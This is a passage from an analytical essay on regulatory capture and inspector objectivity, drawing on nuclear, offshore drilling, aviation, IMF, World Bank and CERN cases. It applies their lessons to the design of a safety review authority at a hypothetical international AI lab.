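In 1983, the General Accounting Office (GAO), which does audits for Congress, reported in *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation For Maintaining Objectivity Of Resident Inspectors* that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had not found objectivity to be a significant problem, though the commission had only limited ways to test for it. Canada had kept two resident inspectors at each plant for about 20 years without requiring them to move, and its regulator had not identified a single case of lost objectivity. Neither regulator seems to have had a good way to detect one. GAO interviewed 21 resident inspectors, but it had not chosen them at random, and they stood to lose an average of $7,700 from a forced move.

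GAO had firmer evidence on the drawbacks of moving inspectors. When the NRC first ordered regional inspectors to live near plants, the share of reactor inspectors it lost each year rose from 3.5 to 17 per cent. Replacements needed 18 to 24 months of training. Even experienced resident inspectors generally said they took one to two years to feel comfortable at a new plant, because American reactors and the companies running them differ so much. An inspector who moved on early would also have missed the deeper problems that some residents said they found after a couple of years, when faults that had first looked isolated formed a pattern.

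Fourteen years later, the NRC's executive director wrote that the five-year limit appeared to have helped keep residents objective, but he offered no comparison to support this (Callan, 1997, *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity*). The paper's staffing figures suggest that inexperience was the more immediate problem. Residents had been at their current plant for 1.4 years on average, and senior residents for 2.1. In the latest year, 39 of roughly 175 residents had left the programme. By the estimate residents gave in 1983, many of those who remained would still have been learning their plants.

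The latest increase in the limit, from seven years to ten, was also meant to help recruitment. Hanson (2025), in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*, supported it because the seven-year limit had made inspector posts hard to fill. The commission agreed and told its staff to assess the results, but the instructions in Safford (2025), *Staff Requirements*, cover only recruitment and retention, so the assessment would not show whether longer postings make inspectors more lenient. In June 2026 the NRC (2026) extended the ten-year limit to resident inspectors at nuclear fuel facilities.

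Limiting the length of each posting may not limit the total time an inspector spends with one plant or company. Since 2024 senior managers have been able to give an inspector more than one tour at the same plant, even without a posting elsewhere in between. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) investigated a complaint about an inspector who had finished a tour, spent several years on work involving the same company, and then become a resident inspector at the company's neighbouring plant. The investigators found no breach of policy, but said the commission's inconsistent guidance could damage confidence in its inspectors.

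### Agreeing with the boss

The commission also has cheaper safeguards than relocating inspectors. According to NRC's *Resident Inspector Program* (2022), it discourages residents from attending social events with plant employees and makes them disclose existing relationships. Under NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*, from March 2025, residents spend at least a week a year inspecting another site. One resident had told GAO that seeing other sites helps because inspectors must judge whether a plant is clean, which is hard to do after seeing only one. Supervisors also watch each inspector at work and make a yearly assessment of their objectivity, which the policy defines as freedom from both partiality and antagonism towards the company.

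These safeguards have weaknesses too. The commission gave itself its lowest rating in 2025 for "objectivity through diverse experience". Aird (2026), in *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025*, blamed a government shutdown and expected a recovery. Even the highest rating would show only that inspectors had gained wider experience, not that they had judged their own plants better.

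The yearly assessment could also penalize inspectors for being independent. Guidelines that GAO reprinted in 1983 counted it as a sign of objectivity if an inspector generally agreed with regional managers about how serious an event was and supported their final decisions. That is a reasonable test if the managers are independent of the company, but if they have become deferential to it, an inspector who remains independent will fail, as Segarra would have at the New York Fed.

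An industry can also influence managers who don't live near a reactor, and limits on resident inspectors' postings don't prevent that. In August 2019, industry representatives met senior NRC managers privately and asked them to halt experiments on electrical faults that can start fires. A manager agreed with their concerns about the test procedures and stopped the experiments the same day. The NRC later ran them under essentially the same procedures, and the inspector general found that repeating them had cost about $377,000.

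### Auditors who come back

Better evidence on familiarity comes from supervisors who visit many sites, because researchers can compare people who have been to a site before with people who haven't. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories that supply international companies. Auditors reported fewer violations when someone on the team had audited the same factory before. They also reported fewer when the team had less experience or training, when all its members were men, and when the factory's owner paid for the audit.

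A long posting gives a supervisor both general experience and familiarity with one site. In this study, auditors with more general experience tended to find more problems, but auditors who already knew a factory tended to report fewer there. A regulator could therefore look for people who have seen many factories but not the one they will inspect. The result can't show why returning auditors reported fewer problems. They may have grown lenient or stopped noticing familiar faults, or the factory may have fixed what they found last time.

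Later harm is a better measure of a supervisor's judgement than the number of violations found. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) compared inspections of American medical-device plants with later product recalls. Inspection results predicted recalls less well when the investigator had been to the plant before. If returning investigators had found fewer faults only because plants had improved, their reports should have predicted recalls just as well. The study therefore supports the idea that familiarity dulls judgement, although the cause could be either complacency or favouritism.

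Visiting a plant every year or two is still very different from working there every day. A visiting auditor becomes somewhat familiar with the plant but learns little about how it runs between visits. A resident supervisor learns far more, which might make up for some of the lost detachment.

### Inspectors from the industry

Makkai and Braithwaite (1992) questioned whether capture is a single trait in *In and Out of the Revolving Door*. They studied Australian government inspectors of nursing homes and found three separate attitudes that people tend to lump together: identifying with the industry, sympathising with the difficulties homes face in meeting the standards, and reluctance to be tough. An inspector could have one without the others. Industry ties had weak effects, which reassured Reiss, so a background in nursing homes poorly predicted who would be lenient.

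For the example lab, this is a reason not to reject reviewers just because they used to train models. A former researcher may sympathise with a team that has lost three weeks to testing and still refuse its run. But the nursing-home inspectors worked for a government department and went back to it after each visit, so the study provides little evidence about people who share a building and an employer with those they inspect. It also measured attitudes partly by asking inspectors about them, and Kwak argues that people often don't know where their views came from.

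### What being there prevents

This matters mainly if on-site supervision does some good, and two studies of American banks suggest that it does. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) uses a natural experiment from 1983, when a regional supervisor of savings and loan associations moved its office from Little Rock to Dallas. Many of its staff did not move, and examinations became less frequent. Institutions in that region then took more risks than similar ones elsewhere, and more of them later failed.

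Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, compared banks of similar size in different Federal Reserve districts. A bank that is among the largest in its district gets more of its supervisors' time than an equally large bank in a district with larger banks. The banks that got more attention had less risky loans and steadier earnings, and did not grow more slowly.

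Both studies show that time spent supervising reduces risk, even among supervisors whom many people regard as deferential. In Carpenter and Moss's terms, any capture in those cases was weak. Neither study compared resident supervisors with visiting ones, or long postings with short ones. The Dallas case also suggests that rotation risks losing experienced supervisors. Dallas lost experienced examiners when an office moved, but the NRC's early losses show that orders to relocate can have the same effect.

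### How long a reviewer should stay

The best length of posting depends on how quickly reviewers learn and how quickly familiarity makes them worse, and no study has measured both in the same job. A simple calculation can at least show how much depends on the second figure. Suppose a new reviewer at the example lab catches 60 per cent of dangerous faults for the first two years, then reaches 90 per cent, and after that loses *d* percentage points a year through familiarity. Averaged over a posting of *L* years, where *L* is at least two, the share caught is

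90 − 60/L − d(L − 2)²/(2L)

The second term is the loss from having beginners, which shrinks as postings get longer. The third is the loss from familiarity, which grows. The average is highest when L² = 4 + 120/d. The best posting lasts eight years if familiarity takes off two points a year, and four years if it takes off ten.

| Length of posting | Faults caught if familiarity costs 2 points a year | Faults caught if it costs 10 points a year |
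|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 70% | 68% |
| 5 years | 76% | 69% |
| 7 years | 78% | 64% |
| 10 years | 78% | 52% |

On these invented figures, extending postings from seven years to ten gains almost nothing if familiarity does little harm, and loses about 12 points if it does a lot of harm. A council that didn't know which was true would do best with about five years. It could then plant faults in models, as it might to test for cognitive capture, and extend the postings if reviewers in their fifth year were as good at finding them as those in their third. The calculation leaves out people who quit because they know they will have to move on. If five-year postings put off the best candidates, the 90 per cent would fall too.

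A nuclear inspector who reaches the NRC's limit can move to another reactor and remain a nuclear inspector. The lab would be the only one of its kind, so reviewers facing a limit would have no equivalent site to move to. As with non-renewable contracts, they would soon be looking for jobs in the research divisions. Moving reviewers between research teams every two or three years would keep most of their knowledge of the lab and weaken individual friendships. It would not help if the whole authority had become deferential, as Beim thought parts of the New York Fed had. In that case the lab would need people from outside, perhaps on exchange from national AI safety institutes.

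Teams that mix veterans and newcomers are the most promising compromise, provided the newcomers don't simply defer. Suppose a reviewer with six years at the lab catches 70 per cent of faults and a newcomer catches 60. If they miss faults independently of each other, together they catch 88 per cent. If the newcomer defers to the veteran, they catch 70, no more than the veteran would alone. The authority could have each reviewer submit a written finding before they discuss the case, and keep both findings on file for the council whatever the head of the authority decides. Segarra had offered her superiors much the same arrangement.

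## Was capture to blame? Nuclear power, offshore drilling and the Boeing 737 MAX

Studies can count the faults that auditors and inspectors miss, but can seldom show who influenced them. Disasters leave better records, because investigators can demand documents and question staff. Critics have blamed capture for weak safety supervision at the US Atomic Energy Commission, for the Gulf of Mexico oil spill of 2010, and for the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019. In all three cases, as in the example lab, some of the supervisors belonged to the same organisation as the people whose work they affected. Carpenter and Moss would ask what the public interest required, how policy moved away from it, and whether a special interest caused the move. A further question is whether something else explains the record just as well.

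### Promoting reactors and policing them

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to run the government's near-monopoly on nuclear technology. In 1954 Congress opened the field to private companies. According to a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the new law made the growth of a commercial industry an urgent national goal. Congress told the commission's five members both "to encourage widespread participation" in peaceful atomic energy and to write rules protecting the public from radiation.

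The two duties came into conflict over emergency cooling. If a large pipe breaks and a reactor loses its cooling water, the fuel can melt even after the chain reaction stops, so an emergency system has to flood the core quickly. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, steam pressure kept most of the emergency water from reaching a mock core. The model was tiny and differed from a real reactor in several ways, so the tests didn't prove that real emergency systems would fail, but they cast doubt on the calculations behind those systems. The commission issued interim safety criteria in June 1971 and kept licensing reactors.

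Critics led by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, challenged the criteria at public hearings. According to Buck (1983), in *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission*, the hearings took up six months between January 1972 and July 1973. Researchers at the commission's own laboratories gave some of the most damaging testimony, saying under cross-examination that they doubted the criteria.

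Those researchers depended on the commission's reactor development division for money. Its head, Milton Shaw, was also in charge of the breeder, a reactor designed to make more fuel than it uses. The journal *Science* published allegations that the division had diverted money from the safety of ordinary reactors to the breeder. The division had also allegedly forbidden safety researchers to contact the commission's regulatory staff directly. Alvin Weinberg, who directed the commission's Oak Ridge laboratory, later recalled a warning from Chet Holifield, a senior member of the congressional committee that oversaw the commission. Holifield told him that if he was worried about reactor safety, it might be time to leave nuclear energy. Weinberg lost his post in 1973.

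If the allegations were true, the people promoting reactors controlled what the regulators could find out. That would meet much of Carpenter and Moss's test. The public needed good evidence that emergency cooling would work before more reactors opened. The commission licensed them without it, and a division with an interest in building reactors had made that evidence harder to get. But the test also requires intent, and there is no proof that Shaw's division meant to weaken licensing.

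Shaw may simply have had a different theory of safety. According to a critical blog post, *How Milton Shaw Blew Nuclear Safety* (2010), he believed large accidents usually grew out of small breakdowns, so preventing the small ones was the best protection. The post is weak evidence of what Shaw thought, but the belief was reasonable. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island began with minor faults, including a valve that stuck open, not a large broken pipe. President Nixon had also made the breeder a national priority in 1971, which could explain where the money went. Neither point is a reason for safety researchers not to talk to regulators.

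Reactor manufacturers and electricity companies also wanted quick licences, but they had little need to capture a commission that Congress had told to promote their industry. Any capture of the commission's safety staff most likely came from another part of the commission.

The hearings pushed the commission towards caution. At the end of 1973 it adopted stricter criteria, which lowered the maximum temperature allowed for fuel cladding in an accident from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. Dixy Lee Ray, who became chair that year, moved safety research for ordinary reactors out of Shaw's control and pressed for much more funding for it. Congress still abolished the commission, and in January 1975 its regulatory work passed to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its development of nuclear technology to a separate agency.

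### The gifts scandal and the oil spill

The Minerals Management Service looked much more like a captured agency. Its roughly 1,600 employees leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the proceeds, and enforced the safety rules for offshore drilling. In 2008 the Interior Department's inspector general accused 19 people of misconduct in a programme that let companies pay in oil and gas instead of cash. Nine had taken gifts from the industry, such as trips and event tickets, and two of those nine also had sexual relationships with industry contacts.

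Nineteen months later, in April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded. Eleven workers died and about 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped into the Gulf. *Captured by Disaster* (Carrigan, 2014) describes the agency as, at first glance, "perhaps the clearest case of capture in recent history".

Carrigan then questioned that impression in *Reform in Real Time*. He explains that the programme belonged to the agency's revenue division, based in Colorado, while most of the engineers and inspectors who regulated drilling worked near the Gulf. Gifts to the people who calculate a company's bills are serious, but they are poor evidence that drilling inspectors were lenient.

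Another explanation, from Interior Secretary Ken Salazar, was that the agency had "three distinct and conflicting missions". An agency that collects oil revenue might hesitate to stop drilling. Carrigan also doubts this. The revenue and offshore divisions were so separate that they had trouble sharing production data. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011), he told a seminar that, if anything, regulation had hindered revenue collection. Between 1986 and 2009, Congress's auditors wrote 34 reports mainly about the agency's revenue work and only seven mainly about its offshore work.

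That comparison could mislead, because a shortage of critical reports may only mean that nobody was looking. Carrigan's own figures suggest that few people in Congress were looking at how the agency regulated. The agency's staff testified at 77 hearings from 1982 to 1995, and 22 of those dealt with regulation. From 1996 to 2009 they testified at 41, and the only one that dealt with regulation was mostly about drilling on land.

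Carrigan gives more weight to what politicians and voters wanted. In 1995 Congress waived government charges on many deep-water leases, although the technology to drill safely at such depths did not yet exist. Every law it passed on offshore drilling from then until 2009 was mainly about finding more oil or collecting more revenue. Presidents Bush and Obama both opened more of the seabed to drilling, and less than three weeks before the explosion Obama said that modern oil rigs "generally don't cause spills". In 1990 Americans polled by Gallup chose environmental protection over economic growth by nearly four to one, but by early 2010 growth led by 15 percentage points.

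All this explains why hardly anyone pressed the agency to be stricter, but it doesn't rule out capture. The oil industry wanted the same policies, and by Stigler's theory it would have sought them through Congress. Hearings and polls can't show how much of the demand for drilling the industry created. Moss and Carpenter, who published Carrigan's first study of the agency, accept that industry influenced it. They also think voters and legislators gave it aims it might not be able to reconcile.

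Carrigan's case against the theory of conflicting duties has another gap. The revenue staff worked far from the safety staff, but the people who leased the seabed worked in the same close-knit division as those who regulated drilling on it. The agency's founders had combined these jobs to end disputes between two older agencies. Carrigan reports that nobody had treated this as a problem before the spill. That is some reassurance, but Congress had paid so little attention to regulation that it might not have noticed a problem.

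One delay does look suspicious. Since the early 1990s, the agency had been working with the American Petroleum Institute, an industry body, on plans for managing safety hazards. It began drafting a rule in 2006 but made the plans compulsory only after the spill. The delay saved companies trouble, but Carpenter and Moss would want evidence of what the companies had done to cause it before calling it capture.

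A stricter regulator might not have prevented the spill either. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *BP and Other Companies Exploited a Regulatory Agency* (2017), accuses the industry of taking advantage of a weak agency. Yet it quotes the presidential commission on the disaster, which called "failure of industry management" the "clear root cause".

### Boeing employees who signed for the government

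The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve every new American aircraft design. For more than 50 years it has let manufacturers' employees do some of the checking, because they know the aircraft and the agency has limited staff. Boeing employees known as authorized representatives checked parts of the 737 MAX on the FAA's behalf while remaining on Boeing's payroll.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in certain conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor at a time. False readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

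*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blamed both Boeing and the FAA, and described the agency's failure as "regulatory capture". Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote the report after an 18-month investigation. They found that the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks (about a third) to Boeing in 2013, and 79 of 91 (87 per cent) by November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft.

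The committee also found records of intent, which most accusations of capture lack. At a meeting in June 2013, Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". They planned to present it as an addition to an existing system, and one of the representatives meant to act for the FAA agreed. Four representatives also knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, a delay the pilot found "catastrophic". The committee found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA. They may not have broken any rule, since not everything the committee criticised was a violation.

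In March 2016 Boeing managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove the system from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed didn't know about the new version until after the first crash.

Much of this evidence shows that Boeing kept information from the FAA, not that it captured the FAA. Officials who approve a change without knowing the facts may be as strict as ever. But some of the representatives, who were supposed to monitor the company from the inside for the agency, knew the facts and kept quiet.

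FAA managers also behaved in ways that fit capture. The agency's specialists objected to how Boeing had protected the MAX's rudder cables and to the lightning protection on the 787. In both cases, according to the House committee, managers overruled them in Boeing's favour. Managers can have good reasons for overruling specialists, but in a 2020 survey for the FAA, 56 per cent of its aircraft certification staff said that there was too much outside influence on the agency and that it was affecting safety.

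Poor communication explains part of the failure as well as capture does. FAA offices responsible for different parts of the MAX didn't share what they knew about MCAS, and an entirely independent agency could have made the same mistake. Delegation is also common abroad, and US airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018 while the FAA relied on it. The committee thought this record had made both Boeing and the FAA complacent. Airlines also fly aircraft for decades, so crash statistics may be slow to reflect a decline in certification quality.

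### Pressure on the representatives

Boeing surveyed its representatives in November 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification, and more than 520 people took part. Of the representatives who responded, 39 per cent had felt undue pressure, and four-fifths of those had felt it more than once. Twenty-nine per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Respondents mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and the confusion of having two roles. Boeing's chief executive told Congress that 97 per cent understood how to report pressure, but people can understand the procedure and still be afraid to use it. In a July letter, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) urged the FAA to pursue its two investigations into Boeing's certification unit, reportedly over undue pressure. The FAA opened the first in June 2019, after both crashes.

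If the same share of the example lab's 40 reviewers felt pressured, about 16 would. Suppose the authority draws three reviewers by lot for each training run. At least one of the three would feel pressured in about 80 per cent of cases, but all three would in only about 6 per cent. If stopping a run takes a unanimous vote, one pressured reviewer could let a dangerous run through. Management would have to intimidate all three to keep a case from the council if any one reviewer can refer it.

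Congress responded to the crashes with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The act requires the FAA to approve each representative a manufacturer chooses and to assign its own advisers to them. Managers who interfere with representatives face penalties, and manufacturers must tell the agency about systems that, like MCAS, can move the controls without a pilot's command. An expert panel that the FAA convened under the act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had made interference less likely, but that managers could still punish representatives through their pay or layoff ranking.

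The act left delegation in place. The FAA took back one job in 2019, issuing the final safety certificate for each individual MAX, but in September 2025 it agreed to let Boeing issue some of those certificates again. It had already renewed Boeing's wider authority for three years from June 2025.

### Which case is closest to the lab

| | Atomic Energy Commission | Minerals Management Service | Boeing and the FAA |
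|---|---|---|---|
| What the public needed | Good evidence that emergency cooling would work | Safety rules that kept up with deep-water drilling | An independent check on MCAS |
| What shifted | The commission kept issuing licences despite doubtful tests | Drilling moved into deeper water while Congress lost interest in regulation | Boeing took over most certification tasks |
| Who pushed | The commission's own development division | Congress, presidents, voters and the industry | Boeing and some FAA managers |
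| Best rival explanation | A legal duty to promote reactors, and a different theory of safety | Political demand for oil | Missing information and poor communication |
| Was it capture? | Plausibly, by colleagues | Not proven | In part |

The Atomic Energy Commission most resembles the example lab. Its five commissioners oversaw both the promoters and the regulators, as the lab's council would oversee both management and the safety authority. The commission's regulators also relied on research the promoters paid for, much as the lab's reviewers would rely on test systems that management maintains.

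As individuals, the lab's reviewers most resemble Boeing's representatives, who also shared an employer with the people whose work they judged. But Boeing's representatives also did engineering work for the company, whereas the lab's reviewers would only review. An outside agency also oversaw Boeing's representatives, even if it often failed to ask the right questions, while only the council would oversee the lab's reviewers.

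The drilling agency's case best shows what could happen if the council, like Congress before the spill, had little interest in being told no.

### What separation changed

Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission gave the new regulator its own research office, so the head of a reactor programme could no longer decide which safety questions it investigated. But many of the regulator's staff came from the old commission and brought their habits with them. After Three Mile Island, a presidential commission found that the old promotional philosophy still influenced how the agency regulated. The industry could also still press the regulator directly, as in 2019, when it persuaded a manager to halt the experiments on electrical faults.

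The Interior Department announced that it would break up the Minerals Management Service a month after the oil spill began. It created separate bodies for leasing, safety and revenue, as Norway and Britain had done much earlier. Carrigan found that the change made little practical difference. The revenue staff had always worked apart from the others. The new leasing and safety bureaus stayed in the same New Orleans office and shared a computer system, and a senior official said that staff could still "walk down the hall" to settle problems. Planners had identified at least 49 ways the two bureaus depended on each other.

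Public opinion didn't change for long either. A month after the explosion, Americans favoured the environment over energy production by 16 percentage points. By March 2011, energy production led by nine, its widest lead in that poll up to then. The new drilling rules and the extra money for inspections may have improved safety more than the reorganisation did, though Carrigan's study doesn't measure their effect on accidents.

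Carrigan found that American agencies with regulatory and other duties do perform worse on average, but this may be because co-ordinating several duties is difficult. In *Structured to Fail* (Carrigan, 2017), he argues that keeping these duties together can still be better than separating them. Separation caused problems at the drilling agency itself. The Interior Department created it in 1982 partly because an older agency had neglected revenue collection. Putting the revenue staff in Colorado gave them expertise and independence, but they then had trouble getting the data they needed from their colleagues in the Gulf.

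A safety authority that moved out of the lab would run a similar risk, because its reviewers would lose quick access to test results. If the same ten governments funded and governed both bodies, the authority would still face any pressure for speed.

The lab could also copy Ray's 1973 reform, which took safety research away from the promoters before Congress split the commission. The authority would need its own research budget, and reviewers would need the right to speak to any researcher without management's permission. Ray could make her change because she was in charge, and a later chair could have reversed it, so these protections too would be safer in the lab's founding treaty.

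## How international organisations have judged their powerful members and their own hazards

In most theories of capture, companies are the captors and a government is supposed to stop them, but at an international lab a government might be the captor. The supervisor would be an international civil servant, who works for an organisation that many governments own jointly and is supposed to take orders from none of them. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank employ such people to report on the countries that fund them. The IMF monitors the economies of its 191 members and warns of dangers. The World Bank lends to poorer countries, and until 2021 it also ranked countries by how easy they made it to do business. In both organisations, members that contribute more capital have more votes.

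### What the IMF told its largest members

The IMF gave few clear warnings before the financial crisis of 2007–2009. As late as April 2007 it was optimistic about the world economy. It had praised the light regulation of American finance and recommended American and British methods to other rich countries.

The IMF's evaluation office is independent of management and works at arm's length from the executive board. *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (IMF Independent Evaluation Office, 2011) draws on internal and published documents, concentrating on 2004 to 2007. It also uses interviews with staff, board members and government officials, as well as focus groups and workshops. The evaluators relied on findings supported by several kinds of evidence and dropped unusual opinions they could not corroborate. This keeps one embittered employee from distorting an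 evaluation, but it could also exclude evidence from the only person who noticed a problem.

The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office mostly blamed shared beliefs. IMF economists were a close-knit group who thought markets would discipline banks and that a crisis in a rich country was unlikely. American and British officials agreed, and they had better data and many highly qualified economists. The office said the IMF was sometimes "in awe of" these officials, which was "perhaps a case of intellectual capture". Kwak described bank regulators deferring to bankers in much the same way.

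Even the IMF's chief economist couldn't change these beliefs. In August 2005 Raghuram Rajan warned a conference of central bankers that new financial products could cause a panic in which banks stopped lending to each other. The IMF put the speech on its website, but nobody followed it up. Some told the evaluators that most staff had thought such a panic improbable. Others said that colleagues had objected to Rajan taking the lead on their subject.

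The evidence of political pressure is mixed. Staff who worked on the US reported no open pressure to change their conclusions. Some other large, rich countries pressed staff to tone down criticism, and governments occasionally asked the IMF to replace members of the team assessing them. Few governments did this, but staff across the IMF knew about it, so it may have discouraged many more people than were removed. Many staff thought they could criticise the largest shareholders only so far, and one said, "you're owned by these governments". The evaluators concluded that political pressure had not been a major factor, with the possible exception of this self-censorship.

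A staff survey gives some support to the idea that people held back. In October 2009, one of the departments whose countries had suffered most asked its staff what had gone wrong. Just under half of the economists agreed that their ideas got a hearing, and one person complained that the department had "no courage to take on countries, especially G7". The evaluators reported percentages but not the number of respondents. The survey also covered only one department and came after a well-known failure, when staff may have preferred blaming timid managers to admitting their own mistakes.

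Governments noticed unequal treatment too. In another survey, 86 per cent of respondents from large emerging economies said the IMF's monitoring served its largest shareholders. These respondents had reason to resent the IMF's criticism, but its own staff also seemed more comfortable harshly assessing smaller rich countries and emerging economies.

IMF staff accepted most of the recommendations but disputed parts of the diagnosis. In their written response (IMF 2011), they objected that "groupthink" described the failure as much as it explained it. They also pointed out that most financial experts outside the IMF had missed the crisis, and that national supervisors had refused to share important data about big banks. The evaluators thought missing data mattered less, because the IMF had ignored or misread much of the data it had, and the gaps hadn't stopped it from praising rich countries'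 financial systems or warning about some emerging economies.

That contrast is good evidence that the IMF was easier on rich members, but it doesn't show why. The US had both the most votes and a great many respected economists, so either could explain the deference. Researchers could try to separate the two by comparing countries that have many votes but few respected economists with countries that have few votes but many such economists. The US probably wouldn't count as having captured the IMF under Carpenter and Moss's definition, because nobody has shown that it deliberately steered the staff. A member powerful enough to get leniency without asking would pass their test more easily than one that had to complain.

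Frequent rotation made it harder for staff to challenge governments. Economists working on countries with complicated financial systems told the evaluators they felt uncomfortable raising difficult issues on their first visit. Reviewers at an AI lab might feel the same when they have just moved to a new research team.

The IMF seems to have kept giving unequal advice after the crisis. The Bretton Woods Project, which campaigns on the IMF and the World Bank, describes a newer evaluation in *IEO's fiscal policy evaluation highlights serious flaws in IMF surveillance* (2026). The evaluation found that the IMF generally advises rich countries to balance sound public finances against a stable economy, but often tells poorer ones to put cutting deficits first. Some of the difference may be sensible, because poorer countries often pay more to borrow.

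### Seven places in the World Bank's rankings

In 2017 the World Bank was negotiating with its members over a capital increase, which Fox Business' *World Bank cancels flagship ‘doing business’ report after investigation* put at $13 billion. China, then the third-largest shareholder, wanted more power in return for more funding. Chinese officials were also complaining that 78th place in the Bank's *Doing Business* rankings didn't reflect their country's reforms. That October, the staff's final figures put China 85th. When the Bank published the rankings two weeks later, China was 78th again.

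The Bank later hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out what had happened. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) drew on 80,000 documents and interviews with more than three dozen current and former employees. The investigators could not recover data from employees' phones because the Bank wiped a phone whenever its user left or upgraded.

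By the investigators' account, aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, first asked staff to add Hong Kong's data to China's, which would have lifted China to 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, rejected that idea for political reasons and asked for other solutions. A few of the report's managers then looked for figures they could plausibly defend changing and found three, including the score for a Chinese law on secured loans, on which experts disagreed. The senior director responsible told the investigators that Georgieva had thanked him for doing his "bit for multilateralism".

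Georgieva denied putting improper pressure on anyone. According to Rappler (2021), she called the idea "outrageous and untrue", rejected any link with the capital increase, and said the investigators had taken some of her comments out of context and falsely told her she was not a subject of their inquiry. Shanta Devarajan, who had led the 2018 report, said she never pressured him. In NDTV's *IMF Chief Accuses Former World Bank President's Office Of Manipulation*, Georgieva pointed out that she had blocked the Hong Kong proposal. Kim told the investigators that his aides might have mistaken his wish to be informed for an instruction, and they found no proof that he had ordered improper changes. Georgieva's adviser Simeon Djankov denied any role in revising the report. The investigators did not believe him because they had an email in which he approved its publication, though he said he could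 not remember the email.

Georgieva was head of the IMF by the time the findings came out, so its board had to decide whether to keep her. BusinessLIVE's *IMF board backs Kristalina Georgieva but US is still wary* (2021) describes France and other European governments supporting her while American and Japanese officials wanted a more thorough review. The board kept her, saying its review "did not conclusively demonstrate" that she had played an improper role (Kurtenbach, *IMF backs Kristalina Georgieva after report she had ranking data manipulated*, 2021). The board may have read the disputed evidence fairly, but it represents member governments, which had their own interests in who ran the IMF. A lab's council would face the same difficulty if someone accused its director.

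Machen and colleagues said they were not alleging improper conduct by any Chinese official, since governments often complained about their rankings. If their account is right, the Bank's leaders distorted a report to please a government whose money they needed, and that government may only have lobbied in the usual way. The lab's council therefore couldn't treat capture by management and capture by a member state as separate problems. A director asking a government for another $5 billion would have a reason to press the safety authority on that government's behalf, even if the government had never mentioned the authority.

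The Bank also sold advice to some of the countries it ranked, and Saudi Arabia had bought a good deal of it, some on subjects the rankings covered. The investigators thought that Djankov had probably changed Saudi data in the 2020 report partly to reward the country for its role at the Bank, which included buying this advice. Djankov said that two other officials had pushed for the changes. They denied asking for Jordan to lose first place on the list of most improved countries, which Saudi Arabia then took. An AI lab could create a similar conflict of interest if it sold a government help with a model that the safety authority then had to approve.

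### Whether a collider could destroy the Earth

CERN's physicists had to judge whether their own machine was dangerous. The Large Hadron Collider, which started up near Geneva in 2008, smashes protons together at higher energies than any earlier machine. Some theories allowed it to create microscopic black holes, and critics feared that one might grow and swallow the planet. Another fear was that it would produce strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert everything they touched into strange matter.

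CERN commissioned a safety review from six physicists, most of them from outside the laboratory, who reported in 2003. They argued that any black holes would evaporate almost at once by a process that Stephen Hawking had predicted but nobody had observed. They thought strangelets would be even harder to make in CERN's new collider than in an existing American one, because the hotter collisions at CERN would break them up as they formed.

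A group of five, four of them on CERN's staff, updated the review in 2008 and put more weight on an argument from cosmic rays, the fast particles that constantly strike the Earth from space. When a cosmic-ray proton hits a proton at rest, it needs an energy of about

E = E_c² / (2mc²)

to match a collision of energy E_c in the machine, where mc² is the energy equivalent of a proton's mass. The collider's design energy was 14 trillion electronvolts and mc² is 0.938 billion, so E is about 10¹⁷ electronvolts. By the group's estimate, some 3 × 10²² cosmic rays at least that energetic have hit the Earth since it formed. The collider's two main experiments would see about 2 × 10¹⁷ collisions in all, so nature had already run the experiment here more than 100,000 times.

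This argument has a gap, because whatever a cosmic ray creates keeps moving at nearly the speed of light and might pass straight through the Earth, whereas the collider could create something slow enough to stay. Steven Giddings of the University of California and Michelangelo Mangano of CERN tried to close the gap by looking at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop a fast black hole. They calculated that any black hole able to destroy the Earth within billions of years would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

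The legal scholar Eric Johnson criticised this process in *The Black Hole Case* (2009) without claiming that the physics was wrong. He asked how a court that couldn't follow the physics should treat assurances from people whose careers depended on the machine. He thought the court could still examine how they had reached their conclusions, including whether they were biased and whether their reasons for confidence kept changing. Those reasons had changed, since the 2003 safety case relied on Hawking's prediction and the 2008 one didn't need it. In 2007 CERN's chief scientific officer, Jos Engelen, told *The New Yorker* that CERN officials had instructions to say the probability of destroying the world was zero rather than very small.

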